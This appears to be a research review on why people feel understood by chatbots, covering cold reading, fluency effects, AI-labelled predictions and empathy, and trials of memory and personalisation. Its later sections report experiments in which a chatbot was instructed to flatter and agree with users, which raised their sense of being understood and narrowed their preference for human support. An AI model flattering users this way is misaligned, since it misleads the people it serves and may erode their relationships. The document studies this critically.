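Updating a belief means multiplying its odds by this ratio. Suppose Dana starts with a 10% chance of insight, or odds of 1 to 9. A statement true of 80% of people would be right 80% of the time without any insight, and at most 100% of the time with it. The ratio is therefore at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, so one such correct statement raises her 10% to no more than about 12%. A correct detail that is true of only 5% of people could have a ratio of up to 1/0.05 = 20, which would raise her 10% to about 69%.

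That assumes the detail was the only guess. If it was the best of thirty guesses, the ratio has to be calculated for getting at least one right. That happens by luck 79% of the time, so the ratio falls to at most 1.27. The detail also has to be unprompted, so nothing Dana once told the chatbot counts. The base rate for "Part of you wants to leave" has to be the rate among people who ask whether to leave a job, not among all employees.

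A high score on general statements can be evidence against insight. A well-informed adviser who is right 95% of the time would get exactly eight out of ten only 7% of the time, because she would usually do better. Someone using statements true of 80% of people would get exactly eight 30% of the time. That score is therefore about four times as likely with general statements as with the adviser.

### Cold reading

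Fortune-tellers can improve on a fixed list of statements by adjusting it to the client. In cold reading, a stranger uses general statements, likely guesses and a person's own reactions to appear to know that person. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading* traces the term to the slang of 1920s psychic mediums, who said that a customer they didn't know had walked in "cold".

In Hyman's account, the reader starts by assuming that people are more alike than different, go through the same major changes in life, and mostly seek readings about love, money or health. The reader then uses the client's clothes, hands, speech and age to guess which problem is most likely, raises it in general terms, watches for a reaction, and drops it or goes further. The client usually soon starts to explain the problem, and the reader later repeats the explanation in different words.

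Hyman illustrated cold reading with a magician's story about a young woman in the 1930s who wore expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes advertised for people with foot trouble. The character reader inferred that she had lost her husband and her income, was now working on her feet, and wanted to hear that she could soon remarry. According to the story, all of this was correct. The story may have been embellished, but each inference is ordinary and would often be right. Cold reading can therefore produce true statements about a person as well as empty ones.

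One of Hyman's thirteen rules for giving readings is to "fish" by phrasing a guess as a question and restating it as a fact if the client says yes. The client may later forget who supplied the information. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked for about three quarters of the time and afterwards insisted that she hadn't said a word. The rule he considered most important is to tell clients in advance that the reading depends on their cooperation and that they should translate it into the terms of their own lives. They then search their memories for something that fits, and remember the reading as more specific than it was.

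A chatbot can't see Dana's shoes, but it can read what she types. If it asks "Is there someone at work who makes this harder?" and builds her answer into the next reading, the exchange has the same structure as fishing. A careful adviser would ask the same question, so the chatbot is fishing only if it later presents her answer as its own discovery.

Hyman thought that readings work because people interpret them as they do ordinary language, where the listener always has to fill in a great deal. He cited an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel invited people to describe a serious personal problem and then ask a counsellor in the next room yes-or-no questions. The answers came from a table of random numbers, but the typical participant was still sure that the counsellor had understood the problem and given sound advice. Hyman also called ELIZA's DOCTOR script "a primitive cold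 reader" because it relied on stock phrases and the user's own words.

Some of Hyman's evidence is weaker than he made it sound. In a 1955 study, 44 students each received two personality sketches, one that psychologists had written from the student's results on a standard test and one general fake. Twenty-six students picked the fake as the better description, and Hyman inferred that general statements have more appeal than accurate ones. But if all 44 had chosen at random, 26 or more would have picked the fake about 15% of the time, so the result suggests only that the students couldn't tell which sketch was theirs. Dickson and Kelly describe another experiment in which senior and graduate students reliably chose their real test profile over a reversed one, while second-year students did not.

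### Writing that is easy to read

The style of a reading may make people more willing to believe it. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily someone takes in information, and people tend to judge a statement truer when it is easier to process. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) tested this by varying the colour of the type, which has no bearing on whether a statement is true. In the study, 229 students read 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Blue and red type was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue were harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at the rate expected by chance, and the easy ones significantly more often.

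The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be dependable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied the colour contrast of statements in two online experiments. People read the high-contrast statements faster but didn't judge them any truer. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

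Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, showed people trivia statements and later tested them on a mix of new statements and paraphrases of the earlier ones, printed in high or low contrast. Repeated content did more than contrast to make a statement seem true, while contrast did more to make it look attractive. For Dana's reading, this suggests that familiar ideas matter more than a clean layout. She has probably read many horoscopes that describe someone who gives more than others notice.

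Language models write text that is easy to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and found the AI's version easier to read about 70% of the time. They also tended to assume that a person had written the more readable one. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models passed along two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive, about a hundred times. Readers found both final versions more credible than the originals, although the cautious text had lost some of its caution. Readers' intentions to act on the texts didn't rise to match.

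Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that good prose used to be a rough sign of competence because it took education and editing to produce, and that with AI it takes little effort. Without any other signal, their 81 participants gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and accurate texts 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance. This shows that the participants couldn't tell true from false, but because all the texts were fluent, it doesn't show that fluency misled them.

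### The comparison with a psychic's con

Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, combined several of these ideas in his essay *The LLMentalist Effect*. He argued that people think chatbots are intelligent because chatbots accidentally reproduce the methods of a fraudulent psychic, and he set out the two processes side by side.

| Stage | Psychic | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Mostly believers attend | Mostly enthusiasts keep using it |
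| Setting | Staff promote the psychic and research the audience | Publicity promises near-human intelligence, and "it's early days" excuses errors |
| Opening | A statement likely to fit someone in the room gets a reaction | The user's prompt supplies the context |
| Test | The person who reacted hears more likely guesses | The user finds the reply specific and keeps talking |
| Loop | The person's answers guide further guesses | Each question brings another plausible reply, and the user finds ways in which it fits |
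| Verdict | The psychic has real powers | The chatbot can think |

Bjarnason suggested that post-training strengthens the loop, because the people who rank replies seldom have time to check facts and so reward whatever sounds accurate. This argument is plausible for statements nobody can check. But on questions with known answers, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored true answers higher more often than not, so the argument doesn't extend to everything a chatbot writes.

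The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, called the essay "Both damning and correct." 18Forty's *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That's a Problem* concludes that ChatGPT follows the vast majority of Hyman's thirteen rules. But a good family doctor also follows many of them, such as showing confidence, listening well and knowing the relevant statistics. Following the rules is therefore weak evidence of a con, just as "you are critical of yourself" is weak evidence of insight because it fits most people.

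Bjarnason's description of the replies as "statistically generic" is also too broad. Forer's sketch was the same for everyone, whereas a model's reply changes with the prompt. *A psychic's con* (2025), a blogger's rebuttal, describes asking ChatGPT which stones to use next in polishing a Japanese blade. The blogger got a specific list and later saw the pattern in the steel emerge. This is a single anecdote, but the result was visible on the blade. The blogger also calls a chatbot's description of their character "brutal. And true", which is the kind of personal validation Forer warned about. A user may find a chatbot's untested verdict on their character as convincing as its sound advice about steel.

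The weakest part of the essay is its claim that language models have no mechanism for reasoning, so any intelligence must be an illusion in the user's mind. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof passes only if each step follows from the rules, so a user reading meaning into it could not have made it pass. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) had already identified the gap in the argument, which is that training something for a simple goal doesn't guarantee a simple result. Evolution selects only for reproduction, and it produced human minds. The paper leaves open how far models have cognition. Checked proofs don't settle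 that either, and they don't make a reading any more accurate, because skill at mathematics supplies no facts about Dana's job.

These objections don't refute the claim that users validate vague replies, and researchers can test it. They could take 100 people who have asked a chatbot about work and show each person two readings, their own and one written for someone of the same age who asked the same question, with star signs and any details the users typed removed from both. If user validation explains why the readings seem to fit, about half would pick their own, and anything from roughly 40 to 60 would be consistent with guessing. If 80 picked their own, the model must have inferred something that distinguished them.

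The word "con" suggests an intention to deceive, which Bjarnason thought unlikely. Even people who give psychic readings may not intend to deceive. Hyman came to believe in palmistry while practising it, and stopped believing only after a professional mentalist suggested that he tell clients the opposite of what their lines indicated and those readings were just as successful. A chatbot can likewise tailor a reading to Dana without anyone meaning to mislead her, because her message makes it more likely to produce some sentences than others and training has favoured sentences that people like.

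## Experiments with invented predictions and with AI labels

In an AI study similar to Hyman's reversed palm readings, Lee and three colleagues gave 238 people predictions about their future behaviour that had no connection to them, and asked how believable the predictions were.

### An investment game

Participants recruited online gave the date, hour and place of their birth and took a short personality test based on the Myers-Briggs. They then played a game in which they divided a virtual $10,000 among high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds. The researchers told them to expect personalised predictions from astrology, personality psychology and AI, based on their play and their answers, but had prepared all the predictions beforehand.

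A randomly chosen half of the participants read, from all three sources, that they relied on reason rather than emotion when investing and that their portfolio would do better than average. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Within each half, the three predictions contained the same claim and differed only in their opening lines and stated basis. The astrological version began with the Moon approaching Saturn. The AI version described an AI turning the participant's "clicks, likes, and digital whispers" into a map of future choices.

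Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for validity (whether it was accurate and convincing), personalisation, usefulness and the reliability of its source. AI predictions had a baseline validity rating of 5.10. Astrology predictions scored 0.66 points lower, while personality psychology predictions scored about the same as AI predictions. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, a difference nearly twice as large as that between AI and astrology.

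Participants therefore believed predictions attributed to AI more than those attributed to astrology, but no more than those attributed to a personality test. Every prediction had a stated source, so the experiment can't show whether naming AI raised belief or naming astrology lowered it. On these figures, even a favourable horoscope would score about 4.4, slightly above the scale's midpoint of 4, although nobody had any evidence that it was right.

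### Good news and bad news

Lee analysed the effect of good and bad news more closely in a separate chapter of the thesis. The chapter uses the same 238 people and ratings, so it isn't a second experiment. Its statistical model is slightly different, so its estimates for validity don't exactly match those above.

| Rating of an AI prediction | Bad news | Good news | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3.83 | 5.20 | 36% |
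| Personalisation | 3.88 | 5.50 | 42% |
| Reliability of the source | 3.39 | 4.30 | 27% |
| Usefulness | 3.72 | 4.53 | 22% |

The percentages depend on where the scale starts. If the same seven answers had been numbered 0 to 6, the validity ratings would have been 2.83 and 4.20, an increase of 48%. The difference in points is more reliable, and it is large. In the raw data for all three sources, favourable predictions averaged 4.89 for validity and unfavourable ones 3.70, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation.

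Dickson and Kelly warned that flattering statements may be true of more people. Random assignment reduces that problem here because the two groups should have contained about the same mix of good and bad investors. If half the participants would do better than average, each forecast was right for about half of the people who received it, yet people believed the favorable one much more. The claim about reason and emotion is less clear, since nobody knows how many participants really were impulsive.

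Good news raised the rating for personalisation the most. People were more willing to agree that a prediction described them very well when it was flattering, even though everyone in their group had received the same claim. Good news also raised the rating of the source by 0.91 points, which fits Forer's conclusion that people who accept a description then accept the method behind it.

### Who believed the predictions

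People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one. Lee calls this kind of trust in AI, which rests more on intuition than on evidence, "rational superstition."

Part of the link may come from the design, because each person read the same claim three times. A woman who already thought of herself as a rational investor would tend to agree with all three favourable predictions, whatever she thought of astrology or AI. Suppose each rating is the sum of two parts that vary equally: how well the claim fits her view of herself and how much she trusts the source. The AI and astrology ratings would then have a correlation of 0.5 because they share the first part, even if trust in AI and trust in astrology were unrelated. Lee's analysis also adjusted for the rating of the personality prediction, which would remove some but not all of this effect.

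Other evidence for the link doesn't depend on the repeated claim. Participants also answered 15 questions about paranormal and religious beliefs, on subjects from unlucky black cats to heaven and hell. Those with stronger beliefs found the AI predictions more valid, personal, reliable and useful. So did people with a more favourable attitude to AI. People more interested in the subject of the predictions also gave higher ratings. Each extra point of interest in their own investing, on a five-point scale, went with a validity rating 0.27 points higher. Older and more conscientious people were more sceptical. Familiarity with AI, astrology or psychology made no clear difference.

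Lee had expected analytic thinkers to find AI more credible than astrology. The measure of analytic thinking combined four trick questions, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place (the answer is second), with questions about whether people enjoy thinking hard. The scores had no clear relation to belief in any of the predictions. One possible reason is that people can work out the answer to a trick question by thinking carefully, but have no comparable way to check a forecast about their portfolio. In the later analysis, analytic people's trust in the source depended slightly less on whether the prediction was favorable, but this was one borderline result among many exploratory ones.

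These links between traits and beliefs are correlations, so they don't show that paranormal belief causes trust in AI. Some people may choose higher numbers on any questionnaire. There is better evidence that good news has a causal effect, because the researchers decided at random who received it.

Nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot, either. The researchers wrote the predictions and used ChatGPT to produce variations, and participants read one short paragraph from each source. Unlike Dana, they couldn't object or add details. No group received true predictions, although the game recorded how each person invested, so the researchers could have identified the impulsive players and told them they were impulsive. The experiment therefore shows that people accept unfounded predictions, but not whether they would have found well-founded ones more convincing.

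### The same words from a person or an AI

Dana's reading contains predictions and also sympathy, such as "the Monday dread makes sense". Several teams have tested whether sympathetic messages work less well when people believe an AI wrote them.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with and gave each of them a reply from either a person or an AI. The researchers separately varied what they told recipients about the source, which let them distinguish the effect of the words from the effect of the label. The invented ratings below illustrate how this works.

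| | Recipient believes a person wrote it | Recipient believes an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| An AI wrote it | 5.5 | 5.0 |

In each column, the AI's words score half a point higher than the person's. In each row, the AI label lowers the score by half a point. When the labels are accurate, the comparison is between the top left and bottom right figures, and the two effects cancel out.

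The real results followed this pattern. The AI's replies made people feel more heard (understood, validated and valued) than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI and human replies did equally well in this experiment when they were accurately labeled. In a follow-up study, outside raters found that the AI kept to emotional support and avoided giving too many practical suggestions. Someone like Dana, who dreads Mondays, may not feel heard if the first response is a list of job sites.

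*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. The researchers used AI to generate the replies and told people that either a human or an AI had written them. People valued the empathy more when they believed it came from a human. Hebrew University's summary of the research, *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, adds that the replies seemed more supportive and caring when people believed this. Even when a reply was labelled as human, people found it less empathic the more they suspected that its author had used AI to edit it.

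Because the words were the same, the difference in ratings must come from what people believed about the author. A fortune-telling service could therefore make its customers feel better understood by presenting a model's readings as a human astrologer's, even though the readings would be no more accurate.

### Choosing a person and preferring the AI's reply

The researchers in those experiments decided which source each person would get, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In their first study, 152 participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source.

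Across four studies, people chose to receive replies from a human more often than from AI. But when they chose AI, they rated the replies as better, thought more effort had gone into them and felt more heard. People were even willing to wait for a human response, according to *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review of this research.

Accurate labels produced a tie in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, so the AI's advantage here needs an explanation. The quality of the human replies may be one reason, since five undergraduates wrote them in the first study, while GPT-4o wrote the AI replies. But the third study used a selected set of human replies, some from trained crisis responders, and if the AI's advantage holds against better writers too, quality can't be the whole explanation. Choice may also matter, because people rated only the replies they had chosen, and someone who picks the AI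 deck may already be more open to its replies.

Either way, a person's choice of adviser poorly predicts how she will rate the advice. Dana might sincerely say that she would rather talk to a friend, and still find the chatbot's reply more comforting than the friend's.

### When an AI label helps

An AI label can also make support more comfortable to receive. For *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (2026), Raveendhran and Foulk asked 600 people to imagine working in a university bookstore and arriving 30 minutes late because of traffic. They listened to a recording of a rude supervisor, described the encounter in a message to a coworker or an AI system, and then heard a message of support, which was identical in both cases.

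People who believed that it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (an average of 3.00 on a five-point scale) than those who believed it came from a coworker (3.45). They were also less anxious (3.19 compared with 3.73). A second study, with 1,099 people, added a stranger from a support hotline. The stranger and the coworker produced similar ratings, so the advantage of AI didn't depend on the awkwardness of confiding in a coworker.

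The benefit was smaller when the support was real. In a third study, 448 people described a bad encounter of their own and received one reply, either from another participant or from a chatbot. The chatbot group again felt less judged, but the groups did not differ significantly in negative feelings, anxiety or stress. The replies varied in quality, which could have hidden a small effect.

Another of their studies seems at first to contradict the research on empathy. All 499 participants chatted with the same GPT-4o chatbot, but the researchers told about half of them they were talking to a trained person at a support hotline. Participants then compared the empathy they had received with what they had expected, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 meant "as expected". The average was 71.9 for people who knew it was an AI and 65.5 for those who thought it was a person.

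The two findings are compatible. Rubin and colleagues compared how much people valued the empathy, while Raveendhran and Foulk compared how far it exceeded people's expectations. Before the conversation, participants had rated the capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7 for AI and 6.18 for humans. Someone who expects a 3 and gets a 5 is more pleasantly surprised than someone who expects a 6 and gets a 6.5, even though the second person rates the empathy she received higher.

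This kind of surprise may not last. The two studies with the recorded message took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Raveendhran and Foulk expect the gap to narrow as people get used to AI support. Dana's first reading may seem remarkable partly because she expected little, and she would expect more from the tenth.

### Authority and empathy

An AI label seems to have opposite effects on predictions and sympathy. Lee's participants found an AI prediction more valid than a horoscope, but people in the empathy experiments valued a sympathetic message less if they thought an AI had written it. One explanation is that a forecast needs data and a method, and people may assume that an AI has both. They value sympathy partly because another person took the trouble to offer it, and few people believe that an AI cares about them.

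That explanation is incomplete, because an AI label can also reduce trust in factual advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a study in which about 1,050 participants rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or a human working with an AI. The AI label lowered ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations and ratings of empathy by 0.27. Advice labelled as coming from a human working with an AI was rated no higher than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone. The label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand, so they didn't rate AI-labelled advice lower on every measure.

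How people rate AI advice may therefore depend more on what it is compared with than on whether they are judging facts or feelings. In Lee's study, AI was rated higher than astrology but only equal to a personality test. In the medical study, it was rated lower than a human adviser on both reliability and empathy. If this reading is right, Dana might trust the chatbot more than a newspaper horoscope and less than a careers adviser, even if all three gave her the same sentence. But the experiments used different texts and scales, so comparisons between them are uncertain.

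Dana's reading comes from an AI that uses astrology, so it also combines two labels that Lee kept apart. The AI might make the birth chart seem more credible, or might itself seem less credible for using one. Researchers could test this by giving the same reading to three groups and telling each group a different source: an AI, an astrologer or an AI astrologer. They would need to ask separately whether the reading was accurate and whether it made people feel cared for, since the label could raise one rating and lower the other.

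## What makes people feel understood over days and weeks

Most of the experiments on AI labels covered a single message or conversation. Someone like Dana may go back to the same chatbot every Sunday night, and over several weeks it could seem more understanding because it agrees with her, remembers what she said, or has just become familiar. Two randomised projects from 2026 help separate these possibilities. One varied how much a chatbot agreed with people, and the other varied how much information it had about them.

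### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people in the United States. The chatbots all used the same November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the same instructions about tone and style. They differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to agree with users and support their reasoning. Models lean towards agreement even without such instructions, so a second model call removed any validating language left in the neutral chatbot's replies. The challenging chatbot had the neutral one's instructions plus a hidden exchange in which a supposed user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in his reasoning. Comparing the sycophantic and neutral chatbots shows the effect of agreement itself, separate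 from the effect of sparing people criticism.

The first two experiments compared what people want from an AI with what they get. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important different kinds of support would be from either an AI or someone close to them. They wanted more emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths) from the person than from the AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both.

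In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one was rated 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for esteem support. With the larger difference, a random member of the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than a random member of the neutral group about 70% of the time. Agreement therefore made people feel more of the support they mainly look for in friends and family, but it hardly changed their ratings for practical advice and new perspectives.

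In the third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to, talked to one of the two chatbots, and predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make the person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). The experiment did not track how the real conversations went.

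The longest experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. One group had no chatbot. People in the other groups had twelve conversations with one of the three chatbots, choosing a personal topic from a list each time. The researchers based the topics on questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do some harm.

People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one from the start, and the difference grew. Feeling understood rose slightly in both groups, and it was the only rating of the conversations that rose over the three weeks. By the twelfth conversation, a user might have felt that the chatbot knew her, even though each conversation began with no record of the earlier ones.

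Stored information can't explain that rise. Users may have become better at explaining themselves, as nine of the 19 people in the two-week trial of *PAIR* said they did. One learned to state emotions outright, and another to open briefly and wait for the follow-up questions. But practice doesn't guarantee a higher rating, since ratings of understanding in that smaller trial rose by only about 0.01 points a day on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. Ibrahim and colleagues report an increase for the sycophantic and neutral chatbots but not for the challenging one, so repeated contact may help only when the chatbot doesn't argue.

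Participants also rated how understood they felt by the people in their lives. The neutral group rated people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot, while the sycophantic group rated them only 0.13 points higher. Most of this difference seems to have come from higher ratings of the chatbot, since the two groups felt about equally understood by other people. The sycophantic group was also more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot. Its preference for asking friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale.

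People in the sycophantic group were a little less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The groups spent similar amounts of time with other people. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

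Ibrahim and colleagues think that friends and family seemed less satisfying because the chatbot came so close to matching them. In their analysis, the narrower gap between them accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the study randomised only which chatbot people used, not the size of the gap. Someone who had just quarrelled with a friend would probably report both a smaller gap and less satisfaction, whichever chatbot she was using. An additional experiment with 1,099 people weakened one rival explanation. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one.

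In the last experiment, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each chatbot, in random order and without labels, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best. They also called it the easiest to talk to more often than those who preferred the challenging chatbot. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

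All three chatbots ran on the same model, and people had told each one about the same amount, so the sycophantic one had no extra information when people decided that it understood them best. Still, more than 45% chose one of the others, so many people don't prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, even after such a short trial.

### Five days of being remembered

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, varied the information available to the chatbot. It analysed data from 992 people who had completed five daily conversations about relationships, each lasting 15 to 20 minutes. The topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

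Participants first filled in a long survey about their personality, values, work, hobbies and recent life events. The researchers presented it as an eligibility check, then randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot started afresh every day. The memory chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. The survey chatbot received a profile that another model had written from the person's survey answers.

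Both personalised chatbots had instructions to use personal details without announcing them. If a user liked quiet places, for example, the chatbot was supposed to recommend the library as a good, quiet spot to study without mentioning her preference. Participants noticed the personalisation anyway. After the last session, they rated four statements, including one that the assistant "seemed to know me well", and the personalised chatbots scored clearly higher.

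| Difference from the control chatbot | Memory | Survey profile |
|---|---|---|
| How personalised it seemed (7-point scale) | +0.80 | +0.94 |
| Closeness, averaged over the five days (7-point scale) | +0.03, within chance | +0.06, within chance |
| Willingness to act on its advice, first day (7-point scale) | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.12, within chance | +0.17, within chance |
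| Plausible suggestions accepted, out of 10 | +0.48 | +0.28, within chance |

People rated their closeness to the AI by choosing which of seven pictures of the self and the AI best showed their relationship. Each further conversation raised closeness by about 0.15 points in all three groups, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Personalisation using the survey profile may have had a small benefit that the trial missed. The margin of error allows for a benefit of up to about 0.3 points, which is about half the increase that came with repeated use. People in every group also found the chatbot more competent and useful as the days passed.

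Part of the increase may have come from the subject matter. If people received the topics in the order the paper lists them, they began by describing an ideal relationship and ended with an old hurt and a conversation they were afraid to have. Talking about such things could make people feel closer to almost any listener. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much the ratings would have changed without one.

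At the end of each session, people rated whether they would act on the chatbot's advice. On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to do so than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find a chatbot presumptuous if it seems to know them before they are acquainted. That could apply to the survey chatbot, but the memory chatbot had no earlier conversations to summarise on the first day, and its users were almost as reluctant. Both personalised chatbots also had longer instructions than the control chatbot, which the researchers acknowledge may explain the difference. Willingness then rose in every group, fastest in the survey group, which had made up about half of its shortfall by the fifth day.

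After the final conversation, the researchers tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and expected ten cents for each one that was physically possible, plus $2 if all of them were. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an assistant, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions on average, but this result was exploratory, and the researchers made dozens of comparisons without correcting for the number of tests.

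One of the "impossible" uses for a paperclip, replacing a compass needle, also works if the paperclip is steel and someone magnetises it first. The task is very different from getting personal advice, too. Everyone saw the same suggestions, and none were based on what the chatbot had learned about each person, so the result is weak evidence of whether Dana would follow bad advice about her job from a chatbot that remembers her manager's name.

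Memory may have had more effect on what people revealed. The researchers used a model to count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in people's messages. The count rose from day to day in every group, and faster in the memory group. However, people in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the others did. A chatbot that draws out more personal details and stores them will have more to mention the next day.

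### Agreement compared with stored knowledge

Together, the two projects suggest that agreement and repeated contact strengthen people's bond with a chatbot more than stored knowledge does. A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations nearly matched friends and family by agreeing with people, while a detailed personal profile barely changed how close people felt.

But the projects measured different things. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people how understood they felt. Akbulut and colleagues mainly asked how close people felt. Only one of their questions was about being known, and they report its score only in combination with those of three other statements on personalisation. Stored knowledge may well make a chatbot seem to know someone, even if five days of it don't make that person feel closer to the chatbot or more willing to take its advice. An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues,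 which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. Access to past chats didn't make a chatbot more appealing, but it did make people see it more as a friend than as a tool.

Agreement may also have contributed to the rise in closeness in the Google DeepMind study. Ibrahim and colleagues had to remove validating language from a model's replies to make it neutral, so if the DeepMind chatbots kept theirs, all three groups used a fairly agreeable chatbot. A trial with four groups could settle this by testing agreeable and neutral chatbots, each with and without memory. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that agreeableness and memory could reinforce each other, since a chatbot with a record of someone's outlook can fit its advice to it.

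Neither project measured whether the chatbot was right about the person. A chatbot that always took Dana's side against her manager could earn high ratings from her even if he had good reason to criticise her work. Akbulut and colleagues could have partly tested this, because the control group also filled in the survey but its chatbot never saw the answers. After five conversations, they could have asked that chatbot to guess, for example, how much each person worries, and then checked whether people felt closer to it when its guesses better matched their answers.

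A smaller study suggests that the right kind of stored information could help. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared two stress-management chatbots over four weeks with 60 people. Both chatbots received summaries of past conversations, and one also received data on sleep, heart rate and activity from a ring its users wore. Of that chatbot's users, 62% agreed that it understood their situation accurately, compared with 39% of the other chatbot's users. They also praised its tailored replies about three times as often, but the two groups rated their chatbots' recommendations about the same.

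The difference in feeling understood, an average of 3.62 versus 3.18 out of 5, could be chance. A study would need more than 90 people in each group to detect a gap of that size reliably. The researchers also did not assign people at random. The two groups had answered different flyers, one of which promised a smart ring to try. Still, a ring can supply facts that a user never typed or even noticed, whereas a summary of past chats consists largely of what the user said. One participant learned that poor sleep was behind their daily stress. Another complained that the chatbot had called their sleep bad after a good night that the ring had scored highly.

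People's impression of a chatbot's memory also depends on more than what it stores. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed people through a series of sessions with an AI and reports that those who enjoyed one session more rated the AI's memory higher at the next. People who rated its memory higher then disclosed more about themselves, and more disclosure was associated with more enjoyment. These are correlations, but they suggest how someone could feel increasingly known by a chatbot that stores nothing about them. If they like talking to it, they may believe it remembers them when it has only responded well to what they just said.

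### What people count as understanding

Users' comments show which replies make them feel understood. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a large technology company brought their own tasks and problems to a chatbot and rated its replies. One was worried about a dog's unusual behaviour and mentioned sometimes cutting its walks short. When the chatbot referred to this later in the conversation, the participant wrote that remembering the shorter walks "made me feel heard". The detail was still in the chatbot's context, so recalling it required no lasting memory.

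Recall can also backfire. One person in the *PAIR* trial was pleased when the agent remembered their new habit of going to a café after work and called it a good change. But 12 of the 19 participants said it forgot things, and one found that it treated an event from three days earlier as ongoing.

People also feel listened to when someone rewords what they have said. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that used 27% of its turns for bare acknowledgements and only 7% for restating what the person had said. Participants who felt listened to pointed to the restatements. They found the acknowledgements hollow because the interviewer kept repeating the same enthusiastic phrases. However, a good paraphrase can be made entirely from what the speaker said.

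The order of a reply also matters. One of the technology workers liked it when the chatbot acknowledged their anxiety before giving advice. Another, struggling with several projects at once, got seven productivity suggestions and called them overwhelming. When the chatbot apologised and offered three more, the participant rated the reply as poor and said that the same exchange with a person would have felt invalidating.

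Suh and colleagues also showed that instructions alone can change these impressions. They randomly assigned people to one of four chatbots, two of which used the same GPT-4 model. Of those two, the one with an added prompt encouraging empathy scored about 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale. The models are old now, but the comparison is useful because the added prompt contained no facts about any user. Users were divided about the chatbot in *Watching AI Think*, which displayed "thinking" text. One felt it was "deliberating my circumstances", while another found its sympathy fake.

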